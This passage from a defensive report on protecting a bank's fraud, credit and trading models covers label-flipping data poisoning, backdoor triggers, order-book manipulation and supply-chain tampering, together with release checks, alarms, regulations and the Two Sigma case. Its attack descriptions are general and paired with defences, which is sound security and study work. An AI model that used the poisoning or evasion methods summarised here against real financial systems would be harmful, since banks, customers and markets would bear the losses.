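The insurance-claims result calls for caution. Kure and colleagues report 74.5% accuracy for the poisoned model, but their figures for recall, precision and false alarm rate imply about 95%. Their model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found random forests much harder to damage. Flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

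The percentage of labels changed also means little unless we know how rare fraud is. At the illustrative bank, five per cent of all labels is 50,000 a day, which nobody could change unnoticed, but five per cent of fraud labels is only 50 a day.

Backdoors can work without lowering ordinary accuracy. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) computed a pattern of changes that made a backdoored model give the attacker's chosen answer when added to almost any record. The attack succeeded nearly every time in most tests on five datasets and got past common outlier checks. But they assume the attacker has full access to the training data, and their pattern can alter every field, including some that a loan applicant can't set.

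*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, which has a co-author at the payments firm Worldline, argues that even many fraudsters working together would find it "incredibly complex" to inject enough transactions to affect training, because real systems process so many. This is convincing for an attack on the whole model, but less so for one that targets thirty customers or one type of payment. At the illustrative bank, 0.01% of a month's payments is 3,000, and the ring that sends 300 undetected frauds a day would supply 9,000 a month.

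### Checks before each release

The bank's models change only when someone releases a new version, so staff can check the data each time. They should start with the checks that take the least effort.

For every training record, the bank should store the source, the arrival time, the person or system that set the label, and every later change. It should also keep a fingerprint of the complete training file. Kure and colleagues describe an earlier defence that used such histories to filter out malicious records and detected more of them than existing methods. They caution that firms may not have complete histories and that the defence's developers did not test it on large datasets.

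Staff can then compare label rates by source. If 60 investigators share the illustrative bank's alerts, each reviews about 1,000 a month and should mark about 40% as fraud. By chance, that share has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. If everyone gets a similar mix of alerts, the comparison would expose an investigator who marks only 33%, but it would miss one who hides 20 frauds a month by marking them genuine, because the rate falls only to 38%. A colleague who rechecks 100 of that investigator's 620 "genuine" decisions has a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the hidden frauds.

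The next check is for records with outsized influence, those whose removal would noticeably change the model's answers. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model once for every record, as Paudice and Muñoz-González (2018) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. The bank handles 30 million payments a month, so it can measure influence this way only for batches, such as all the records from one broker or one merchant.

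A less demanding method looks for records whose labels disagree with those of similar records. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested it on images after an attacker had changed 3% of the labels. In one test, they used the poisoned model to decide which images were similar, and the check rated a corrupted image as more suspicious than a clean one only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they used a model that had never seen the labels, the figure was 97%. A bank should therefore not use its current fraud model to judge the labels it was trained on.

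This method could miss the ring's repaid loans, because their labels are true. A search for unusual records would not catch everything either. Outlier filters failed against the frauds in the Italian experiment because the attacker had copied each victim's normal behaviour.

The bank can test a suspect batch of training data by training the model with and without it. If the version trained with a certain broker's 250 past loans would approve 180 of this month's applications that the other version would reject, and 150 of those came from the same broker, staff should investigate the broker. Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data can also disagree about borderline cases, and the bank should first measure how often they do.

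Dey and Islam also recommend judging any data-cleaning method by testing the retrained model. In two of their four tests, the method that was better at ranking the corrupted labels produced a model whose backdoor worked more than twice as often as with the other method. Deleting more suspect records also stopped helping after a point. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict a quantity, such as the size of a loss, some defences left the model worse than no defence did.

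Paladini and colleagues had more success by adding data. They altered the recipient and connection details of genuine transfers, kept those that fooled the model, labelled them as fraud and retrained the model. For XGBoost, this stopped all theft in four of the six settings where the attacker had limited knowledge. False alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model, and the defence was weaker once an attacker had committed one fraud undetected.

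**Running the new version beside the old one.** For about a week, the new version scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. Suppose each flags 2,000 payments a day and they agree on 1,700. Investigators already review the 300 that only the old version flags, and find 150 frauds. The bank calls the cardholders behind 100 of the 300 that only the new version flags, and finds 30 frauds, which suggests about 90 among all 300. The new version would catch about 60 fewer frauds a day, at a cost of $18,000. If the 150 frauds it missed cluster at a few merchants, staff should recheck those merchants' training records.

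This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that nobody triggers during the week. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) designed poisoning for bank-style transaction histories so that the corrupted model would match a clean one on ordinary test data. Two versions trained on the same poisoned records may also produce matching outputs. The new version still has to pass the attack test and release rule described earlier.

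The bank should keep several old versions of the model, each with its thresholds, code and training data, and rehearse switching back to them. If a slow attack began with version 28, going back from version 31 to version 30 would leave a compromised model in use. Version 27 would be clean but four months older. If recall drops by one percentage point for each month of age, using it would let through 40 more frauds a day, at a daily cost of $12,000. That may be acceptable for the few days it takes to remove the bad records and retrain. Staff must also correct the customer histories that feed the model, since a missed fraud makes the next one look more like the customer's usual spending.

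### How often to retrain

Suppose again that the fraud model's recall drops by one percentage point a month after each retraining, which costs $3,000 a day for each point, and that a full set of checks costs $10,000. The yearly costs are:

| Retraining | Extra fraud from an ageing model | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | $0.13 million | $0.52 million | $0.65 million |
| Monthly | $0.55 million | $0.12 million | $0.67 million |
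| Quarterly | $1.64 million | $0.04 million | $1.68 million |

Weekly and monthly retraining cost about the same, but a weekly schedule leaves little time to run two versions of the model side by side. A busy team may be tempted to skip the checks, because unchecked weekly retraining is by far the cheapest option. It would save about $540,000 a year compared with checked monthly retraining, but the ring's 300 frauds a day would cancel out that saving in six days.

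The limited evidence doesn't show that slower retraining alone stops poisoning. Paladini and colleagues found little difference between weekly and two-weekly updates. The main exception was a neural network targeted by an attacker with full knowledge, where weekly updates nearly doubled the theft compared with two-weekly ones. They didn't test monthly or quarterly schedules, which would have given more customers time to complain before each update.

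The bank can also retrain often without using the newest labels. If it leaves out unconfirmed payments from the last ten days, most victims have time to report fraud before the model trains on those payments. For urgent new patterns, it can add temporary blocking rules based on frauds that investigators have confirmed. Missed fraud can't loosen these rules, though false disputes that investigators don't check could still make them too strict.

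Retraining a credit model is less urgent, because each month adds only one more month of loans that have reached the twelve-month mark. Quarterly or even yearly retraining loses little in normal times and leaves time for every check. A recession is a reason to retrain sooner, but the bank can tighten its approval threshold while it checks the data.

Tabular foundation models, a newer type of general-purpose model, read a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. Changing the table changes their answers without retraining, so there is no pause in which to check the new data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests attacks that relabel malicious example rows as benign or plant a trigger in them. A bank that uses such a model should check every change to the example table as it would a new release, and keep a saved copy it can restore.

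## Testing and watching trading models

Opponents of a trading model can change its input by placing orders, and a false news story can move prices even if its author never trades. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) cites press reports from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's name to spread a rumour of an explosion at the White House and US shares briefly plunged. AI agents that read the news would take in such a story directly, while a model that uses only prices would react to the fall.

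An opponent can also profit from a model's weakness without breaking any rule. Suppose the illustrative bank's trading model always buys after three price rises in a row. A competitor who notices can buy after the second rise and sell to the bank after the third. Spoofing, by contrast, has been illegal in the United States since 2010. A spoofer places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before they are filled. The bank loses money either way, so it should monitor for both and let its compliance staff decide which cases to report.

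### Early experiments on order books and prices

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models through the order book. They used Nasdaq data from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model was given one minute of an average price and predicted whether that average would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. The average covered the ten best buy and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues note that even profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points.

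The simulated attacker could use up to $100,000 to add orders at those twenty prices. On Ford shares, orders worth about $24,000 on average cut one neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. Those orders made up 0.4% of the shares on the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million cut accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, so the damage came from the choice of orders rather than their size.

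This attacker knew everything about the model and saw the whole minute before placing the first order, neither of which is possible in real trading. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also prepared a fixed sequence of orders on old data and replayed it on new data against models the attacker had never seen. A sequence built on one neural network made a different network give the attacker's chosen answer in 40% of the relevant cases that it would otherwise have got right. Some of the patterns the search found resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed it to spoof.

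Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the price feed by intercepting it, hacking the broker that supplies it, or being that broker. They trained three neural networks on one-minute prices of large American companies. Each network used 25 minutes of data to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five, and was right about two-thirds of the time. The attacker used three days of data to prepare one small pattern of price changes, then added it to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or a few cents on a $141 share.

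With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average. Half of the test cases were real rises, so many of these predictions were correct. A second measure suggests that the pattern changed about 40% of predictions, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size. The pattern worked least well in a week of February 2018 when the market fell sharply. Patterns made for one network worked almost as well on the others, but all three networks used the same code to prepare data, so a firm with its own code might be harder to fool.

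Later research has put more realistic limits on attacks. In their 2026 survey, Zeng and colleagues list attacks that change only a few points in a price series, attacks that stay within a liquidity budget, and one that flips training labels to distort trading signals. A liquidity budget limits the attacker to orders that the market could plausibly absorb, which is closer to what a real trader could do than changing every price slightly.

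### Whether the attacks would make money

Neither early experiment shows that an attacker would have made a profit. Goldblum and colleagues put the average cost of an attack below $1, but left out transaction fees, which matter when the gain per share is small. Suppose an attacker places decoy orders for 5,000 shares, and 40% of the time the victim responds by buying 5,000 shares from the attacker at one cent too much per share. Each success earns $50 before fees. Sometimes other traders fill the decoy orders, and the attacker loses one cent a share, or $50, reselling the shares.

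| Illustrative attack on a $9 share | No fees | Fee of 0.3 cents a share on every trade |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from a success | $50 | $20 |
| Average profit per attempt, before losses on decoys | $20 | $8 |
| Loss when other traders fill the decoys | $50 | $80 |
| Attack breaks even if the decoys are filled in | 40% of attempts | 10% of attempts |

Some exchanges pay traders a rebate for orders that wait in the order book, which would help the attacker. The calculation also assumes that a manipulated prediction always leads to a trade, but many trading systems trade only when the expected gain exceeds their costs.

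Delay also limits the order-book attack. Nehemya and colleagues argue that it suits only shares with low trading volume, because a busy book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. Yet Goldblum and colleagues barely managed to impair their models on Nvidia, which traded about a fifth as much as Ford. Nvidia then cost about $180 a share, so even one share was too large a step for fine adjustments. If both are right, the attack works best on cheap shares that trade often enough to have a thick order book, but not so fast that the attacker's orders arrive too late.

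Goldblum and colleagues replayed historical order books, so the other traders in their simulation could not react. In a live market, some would trade against the decoy orders and others would move their own orders. These reactions could weaken the attack, or strengthen it if the same pattern misled other algorithms.

An attacker who controls the price feed avoids most of these problems, but has to break into the feed or own it. The victim would also have a simple way to notice the attack, because the prices on its completed trades would keep differing from those on its feed. Nehemya and colleagues measured predictions, not trading profits.

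Nehemya and colleagues also tested several defences. One detector failed to find the altered data, and another found more but raised many false alarms. Retraining a model with 40% altered examples cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered data from nearly 70% to just under 60%. Comparing feeds from several brokers is much simpler. They warn about the cost for individual traders and about timing mismatches, but a bank can usually afford a second feed and measure the normal differences between the two.

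In its own quarterly test, the bank should measure the attacker's profit as well as the share of predictions that change. It can replay recorded order books, insert the attacker's orders after a realistic delay, deduct fees, and repeat the test with simulated traders who respond to those orders. If the attack loses money under every reasonable assumption, the bank can fix the weakness later, unless it causes the bank large losses, since a software fault could trigger the same behaviour by accident.

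### The Two Sigma case

The best-documented failure to protect trading models involved an employee of Two Sigma, a large investment firm that trades mainly by computer model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a settled order against the firm on 16 January 2025. Two Sigma kept the parameters of its live models, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into forecasts, in a database. Many staff could edit them without the review that the firm applied to code changes.

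According to the order, employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not deal with it until August 2023. Meanwhile, one of its modellers made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Some client funds did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, while others did about $165 million worse. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered a separate charge that its agreements with departing employees had breached whistleblower protections.

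The SEC later sued the modeller, Jian Wu. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly told the firm that these models' forecasts were unique, when the changes had made them effectively copy those of the firm's other models. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, alleging that the scheme earned Wu $23.5 million, as Stempel (2025) reported in *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*. Two Sigma dismissed Wu in 2024. The allegations are unproven, and Wu was still at large when the charges were announced, according to Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*.

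The firm had known about the weakness for about two years and eight months before the first alleged change. Requiring a second person to approve each parameter change would probably have prevented most of the damage. Without that control, three checks could have detected the changes much sooner:

- **Comparing parameters.** Each night, software could compare a fingerprint of every live model's parameters with the approved version. It would have reported the first unauthorised change within a day, provided that the modeller could not also edit the approved copy.
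- **Comparing forecasts.** A model that copies others produces forecasts that move with theirs. Suppose a new model's forecasts for 1,000 shares have a correlation of 0.2 with those of the existing models when the firm approves it. If the forecasts were independent across shares, chance would move a daily figure by about 0.03, so a jump to 0.9 would be obvious. Real forecasts are related, and the firm should set the alarm from past variation.
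- **Rerunning the approved version.** The firm could feed the same data to a protected copy of the approved model and compare the orders it would have placed with the actual ones.

An alarm based only on losses might not have gone off, because the gains were more than twice the losses. The gains went to different clients, so they didn't help those who had lost money. A firm should investigate unexplained profits as well as losses, and check each client's account separately. It should be especially careful about letting people edit live models when their pay depends on how original or profitable those models appear.

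### The European rules on algorithmic trading

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied since January 2018. It covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade financial instruments on exchanges and similar venues, and Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. The British copy, *General organisational requirements*, contains these controls:

| Control | Main requirement | What it can miss |
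|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes; limit the number of messages; stop a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | An attack that makes the model place many ordinary orders |
| Live monitoring | The trader and an independent risk team watch all algorithmic trading; alerts appear within five seconds | Manipulation by others, since the duty is to look for disorderly trading by the firm and its clients |
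| Kill function | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Losses on positions that the firm already holds |
| Change records | Record when someone materially changed the software, who did so, who approved it and what changed | Parameter edits, if the firm doesn't count them as software changes |
| Yearly self-assessment | Validate algorithms, controls and governance; have internal audit check the report and senior management approve it | Weaknesses that appear between assessments |
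| Yearly security tests | Run penetration tests and vulnerability scans | Weaknesses that someone can exploit by trading normally |

The five-second limit applies to the alert, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. According to the FCA's copy of a companion regulation for trading venues, alerts need to be almost instantaneous to be effective. Firms must also run automated surveillance for market manipulation in trading through their own systems, but those alerts can come the next trading day. Most of these controls protect the market from the firm, so a bank that wants protection from other traders has to add its own checks.

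The yearly stress test has a similar limit. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A model could process all that traffic and still be deceived by a few well-placed orders. The bank can add a deception test to the same exercise, in the separate test environment that the regulation already requires.

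In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority published a non-binding briefing on these rules for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). It includes a section on AI, which the regulation does not specifically address. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, firms should manage the risk that many small changes add up to a material change that nobody has tested. As with the fraud model, comparing each version only with the previous one would miss that cumulative change, so the bank should also compare each one with the last version that passed a full test.

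CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that a material change is any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. The parameter edits at Two Sigma would clearly have met that description. Firms should have hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks too, which warn the trader before submission. Firms should also keep statistics on how often each limit is triggered, since one that never triggers may be too loose.

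The illustrative bank should check whether these rules apply to its model. They would apply if the model trades currency futures on an EU exchange, but generally not if it only buys and sells currencies for immediate delivery, because EU law doesn't treat those trades as financial instruments. Even if the rules don't apply, the bank could use the regulation as a checklist.

### The American market access rule

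The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers and dealers that trade securities directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give customers such access. These firms must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. Only approved people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The rule sets no five-second deadline and does not expressly require a kill function.

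The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. In its *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification. FINRA also expects firms to document changes to limits during the day, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. These records are useful to audit because anyone who can raise a limit can remove its protection for part of the day.

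In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements without new costs or deadlines, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) reports. The renewal added no duty to test models against manipulation.

An investment fund that trades through a broker benefits from the broker's limits, but the broker sets them mainly to prevent excessive exposure and obvious errors. The broker can't know which shares the fund's models were supposed to buy. Orders resulting from unauthorised changes like those at Two Sigma could pass all these checks if each order had a normal price and size.

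### An illustrative alarm

An attack that costs $4,200 a minute would reach the illustrative bank's daily loss limit of $250,000 in about an hour, so the bank needs an earlier alarm. It can compare three measures each minute with their usual values at that time of day:

- **Fills** are the model's completed trades. An attacker who provokes the model into trading will usually increase them.
- **Order-book imbalance** shows whether buy or sell orders dominate. If *B* is the amount that traders offer to buy at the ten best prices and *A* is the amount they offer to sell, the imbalance is (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*). It ranges from −1, with only sell orders, to 1, with only buy orders.
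- **Profit or loss per minute** includes changes in the value of the positions the model holds.

Suppose the bank sees the following figures at 10:32 one morning:

| Measure | Expected | Standard deviation | Observed | Distance from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills | 40 | 8 | 68 | 3.5 standard deviations above |
| Imbalance | 0 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 3.2 above |
| Profit or loss | $20 profit | $1,000 | $4,180 loss | 4.2 below |

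The bank might stop the model when its loss and at least one of the other measures are more than three standard deviations from normal in the same minute. In this case, all three measures are that far from normal. An alarm on losses alone would go off by chance about twice every three days, assuming a 500-minute trading day and normally distributed results. Under the same assumptions, and if the measures were independent, the combined rule would halt the model by mistake about once in 366 trading days.

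As with paired fraud detectors, the real rate of false halts would be much higher. The reasons here are that an interest-rate announcement can move all three measures at once and that extreme minutes are more common than a normal distribution predicts. The bank should count the false halts that would have occurred over at least a year of past trading. It can use wider ranges around scheduled announcements, but an attacker may choose those minutes because the ranges are wider.

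A slower attack needs a different alarm. If an opponent takes an extra $500 a minute, the loss is only half a standard deviation and rarely stands out. The CUSUM chart described earlier would detect it after about 38 minutes on average, by which time the attack would have taken about $19,000. With the same settings, the chart would also raise a false alarm about once a day, so it should alert a person rather than stop the model.

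After an alarm, staff can check whether large orders disappeared just after the model traded, and whether the price then returned to its earlier level. Both are typical of spoofing, but honest traders also cancel orders when prices move. On an anonymous exchange, the bank can't see whether one trader placed all the suspicious orders. The exchange can see this, so the bank should know in advance whom to call there.

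### Halting wrongly and halting late

Suppose a replay of last year's trading shows 24 false halts. Each lasts 30 minutes and loses $600 in expected profit. The model typically holds $20 million of a currency, and selling it quickly in a calm market costs another 0.01%, or $2,000. The 24 false halts therefore cost about $62,000 a year.

| Time to halt a $4,200-a-minute attack | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $350 |
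| 1 minute | $4,200 |
| 15 minutes, while someone investigates | $63,000 |
| About an hour, at the daily loss limit | $250,000 |

Compared with trading for another 15 minutes while someone investigates, an automatic halt pays for itself if about one alarm in 25 is real. In a disturbed market, selling the currency quickly might cost 0.1%, or $20,000, and about one alarm in four would have to be real for the halt to pay for itself.

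Cancelling orders and selling positions should therefore be separate decisions. The bank can cancel all its orders at once and hold the $20 million position while someone decides what to do with it. If the currency's value typically varies by 0.5% over a day, the position could easily gain or lose about $14,000 in half an hour. Holding it is a risk, but the gains and losses average close to zero, whereas a forced sale always costs money. The European regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, which a sudden sale of a large position might cause.

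Halting late can cost far more than in this example. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. No attacker was involved. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

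An attacker, such as a competitor, could also learn which pattern of orders stops the bank's model and trigger a halt to remove the bank from the market at a profitable moment. The bank should keep its exact alarm levels secret and look for halts that repeatedly help the same kind of trade. It should also require someone other than the trader to approve a restart, with a written reason. Otherwise, staff under pressure to resume trading may switch the model back on while the attacker is still waiting.

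## Checking software, model files and vendors

A fraud model can pass every attack test and still make wrong decisions if someone tampers with the software around it. The illustrative bank's model is a file on a disk that runs on one modelling library and 40 other packages, most of them free code that people outside the bank maintain. A serving program receives each payment, looks up the card's history, passes both to the model and returns a decision. One of the model's inputs, the device-risk score, comes from a vendor whose systems the bank can't see.

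Suppose an intruder gets into the serving program and makes it return a score of zero for every payment to one merchant. The quarterly attack test would miss this if the testers ran it on a separate copy of the model. As with a trading model, the bank can catch the change by rerunning the day's stored inputs on a protected copy and comparing the results with the live scores. The scores should match, so even a few differences need an explanation. But they would also match if both copies used the same corrupted library, so the bank has to check the components as well.

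### Component lists and published flaws

A software bill of materials lists every package in a system, with its exact version. The bank's engineers may have chosen only six of the fraud model's 41 packages, with the other 35 installed because those six required them. The program that builds the system should generate the list, because staff working from memory would leave out most of the packages. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said firms should be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, libraries and services in their networks.

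Software then compares the list with public databases of known flaws. The bank can repeat the comparison whenever a database adds an entry, without scanning its servers. Otherwise, a bank that scans every Monday to meet DORA's weekly minimum might not notice a flaw announced on Tuesday until six days later.

Many matches turn out not to matter. The comparison might find 12 known flaws in the 41 packages, with only two in code that handles data from outside the bank. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA suggests that firms consider whether they can prioritise flaws by how easily someone could exploit them, how exposed they are, whether an attacker could combine several, what other controls are in place and which business services they would affect. For the fraud model, a flaw in the package that reads incoming payment messages should be fixed before one in a chart-drawing package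 on the same server. The bank should probably delete the chart-drawing package.

The comparison can't reveal a flaw that nobody has published or a malicious package that nobody has reported. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux got the malicious package, which copied files and access keys from their computers. A bank can reduce this risk by installing packages only from its own store of approved versions and by waiting a few days before approving routine releases. Waiting is too risky when a release fixes a serious flaw.

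### Signing and scanning model files

The bank's inventory holds a fingerprint of each model file, but someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the fingerprint. A digital signature is harder to forge because the signer needs a secret key to compute it from the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The bank's release software should sign each version that passes the attack test, and the serving program should load only files with a valid signature. The engineers who build models should not have access to the secret key. The bank will eventually have to replace the cryptography behind these signatures. Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, writes in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) that the move to algorithms that can resist quantum computers "must start now".

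A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may already have been harmful when it was signed. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had put malicious code into the system that SolarWinds used to build its network management software. SolarWinds then signed and distributed an infected update, which as many as 18,000 customers installed.

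Scanning looks for harmful code inside the file. Many Python tools save models as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the model. An attacker can add an instruction that connects to another computer, and it will run as soon as someone loads the model. Scanners search for such instructions without loading the file, but they mostly rely on lists of known dangerous commands, and an attacker may find one that isn't listed. A format that holds only the model's structure and numbers is safer. XGBoost, for example, can save its trees as JSON text.

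A file without executable code can still contain a corrupted model. Suppose an employee edits a few decision trees in a fraud model so that any payment of exactly $237.41 gets a low fraud score. A scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect the edit, and an attack test is unlikely to try that amount. The signature check exposes the edit only if the employee made it after the release. To catch an earlier edit, a second person can retrain the model from the stored data, code and random seed, and compare the result with the file. This works only if the bank has made its training exactly repeatable, which takes some effort, and it won't help if the employee corrupted the training data instead.

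### Less time to patch

When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Turning the flaw into a working attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks, so a bank that patched once a month was often fast enough. AI models can now do much of this work, and they also find flaws that nobody has reported. British regulators say advanced systems can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

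Banks will also have more patches to install, because software developers use the same AI models to find flaws in their own products. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges organisations to prepare for patches that address "decades of technical debt", meaning old, unfixed weaknesses. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities say in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that attackers could target flaws in infrastructure that many firms share. A flaw in a common modelling library could expose fraud models at hundreds of banks at once.

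The European Central Bank responded on 7 July 2026, when Buch wrote to the chief executive of each bank it supervises directly. The ECB gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The letter does not require banks to fix their gaps by that date, although the headline of Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026), in American Banker, said it did. Buch told them to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found. Pape reports that the letter also applies to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

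Buch asks banks to identify their technology, including third-party software and open-source components, and to protect whatever is exposed to the internet first. They should prepare to install more patches more often, and have enough staff to do it. Their procedures for approving changes should allow urgent fixes without making systems unstable, and their contracts with suppliers should reflect this. The ECB is monitoring each bank's progress and will compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions. To free up staff, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

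The letter covers attacks on computer systems, so the plan should include the fraud model's server. It does not cover testing whether thieves can evade the model. The illustrative bank could commit to listing the components of all three models by December and to installing critical fixes on the fraud model's server within 24 hours.

On 19 November, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published non-binding "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. They are not formally consulting on them. According to Financial News, the regulators want firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management". Firms would continuously look for any weakness an attacker could exploit, starting with external-facing systems and working inwards. Like DORA's definition of a vulnerability, this covers weaknesses in the fraud model itself, although most of the advice concerns ordinary software.

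The regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which installs a fix without interrupting the service. They also say firms may use AI to look for weaknesses but should validate the results, because an advanced system can give different answers each time it runs the same assessment. A bank that scans its serving program with a language model should not treat one clean result as proof that the program is safe.

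The same day, the regulators issued draft guidance on cyber resilience, open for comment until 26 February 2027. It explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*). British banks therefore have no equivalent of the ECB's 31 October deadline, but many firms seem to be paying attention. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that patching and vulnerability management had gained the most management attention because of advanced AI, Financial News reports.

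### Patching without changing decisions

Fast patching also has risks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. A bad update to a fraud model's software may be harder to notice, because the system keeps running. For example, a new version of a library might treat a missing value as zero when the old version treated it as unknown. If new customers have no entry for "days since last purchase", the model would score them as if they had bought something that day, and might let more fraud through.

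Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA asks firms whether they can fix urgent flaws fast enough while managing the risk of the change itself. The illustrative bank can roughly compare the risk of delaying a fix with the risk of installing it untested. Suppose the package that reads payment messages has a flaw, and a successful attack would cost $5 million. Suppose also that one in 20 such updates changes the model's scores enough to cut recall by four percentage points. That would cost $12,000 a day for the eleven days the bank takes to notice, or $132,000, so installing an untested update costs $6,600 on average. Replaying recorded payments through the updated software would catch nine in ten of these faults.

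| Illustrative choice | Expected cost if the daily chance of attack is 0.1% | Expected cost if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Install immediately, without a test | $6,600 | $6,600 |
| Test for two hours, then install | $1,100 | $4,800 |
| Test for a day, then install | $5,700 | $50,700 |
| Wait two weeks for the next model release | $70,000 | $657,000 |

At the lower attack rate, the test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 29 hours. At the higher rate, the limit is about three hours, so a bank whose test takes a whole day is better off installing the update untested. The probabilities are guesses, but waiting two weeks for the next release is by far the worst choice in both columns. The bank should focus on making the test faster.

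A software patch is easier to test than a new version of the model, because the model hasn't changed and should give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. The bank can run the previous day's million payments through the old and new software and count the decisions that differ, without knowing which payments were fraudulent. A few servers can do this well within two hours. If nothing differs, the last attack test still describes how the model responds to disguised payments. If 500 decisions differ, engineers can look for what those payments have in common, such as a missing field.

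While the test runs, the bank can often reduce the danger by other means, such as blocking the kind of message that triggers the flaw. After the test, it can install the patch on one of its ten servers for an hour before patching the other nine. The bank can usually patch operating systems and web software automatically, as the British regulators suggest, but for any package that handles the model's inputs or arithmetic, the replay test should run automatically before installation. The bank also has to keep the old software ready to restore. Retraining the model later with the patched library may produce a different model, even if the data is identical, and the retrained model must pass the full release test.

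### How well firms understand vendors' models

The bank can't replay payments through an update to a vendor's model before the vendor installs it, and may not know when the model has been updated. Members of an industry group convened by the Bank of England noted that firms may have little control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

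This position is increasingly common. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers' share of highly material systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in the Bank of England survey of October 2026, described earlier. Their share of all AI systems was 39%. These are percentages of systems, not firms, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, so the choices of a few large firms could strongly affect them.

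According to Wraight, 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI they used, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied instead on vendors' assurances and contractual arrangements. If these percentages refer to the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, only about 25 firms claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems. The firms assessed their own knowledge, and some may have overstated it.

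Fifty-four percent of respondents named applying model risk management to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, and 34% said limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. Supervisors are unlikely to solve these problems for them. British regulators now have direct powers over Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Treasury has designated as critical to finance, but the list does not include specialists that sell device-risk scores. Wraight notes that banks remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers.

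### Monitoring a model the bank can't inspect

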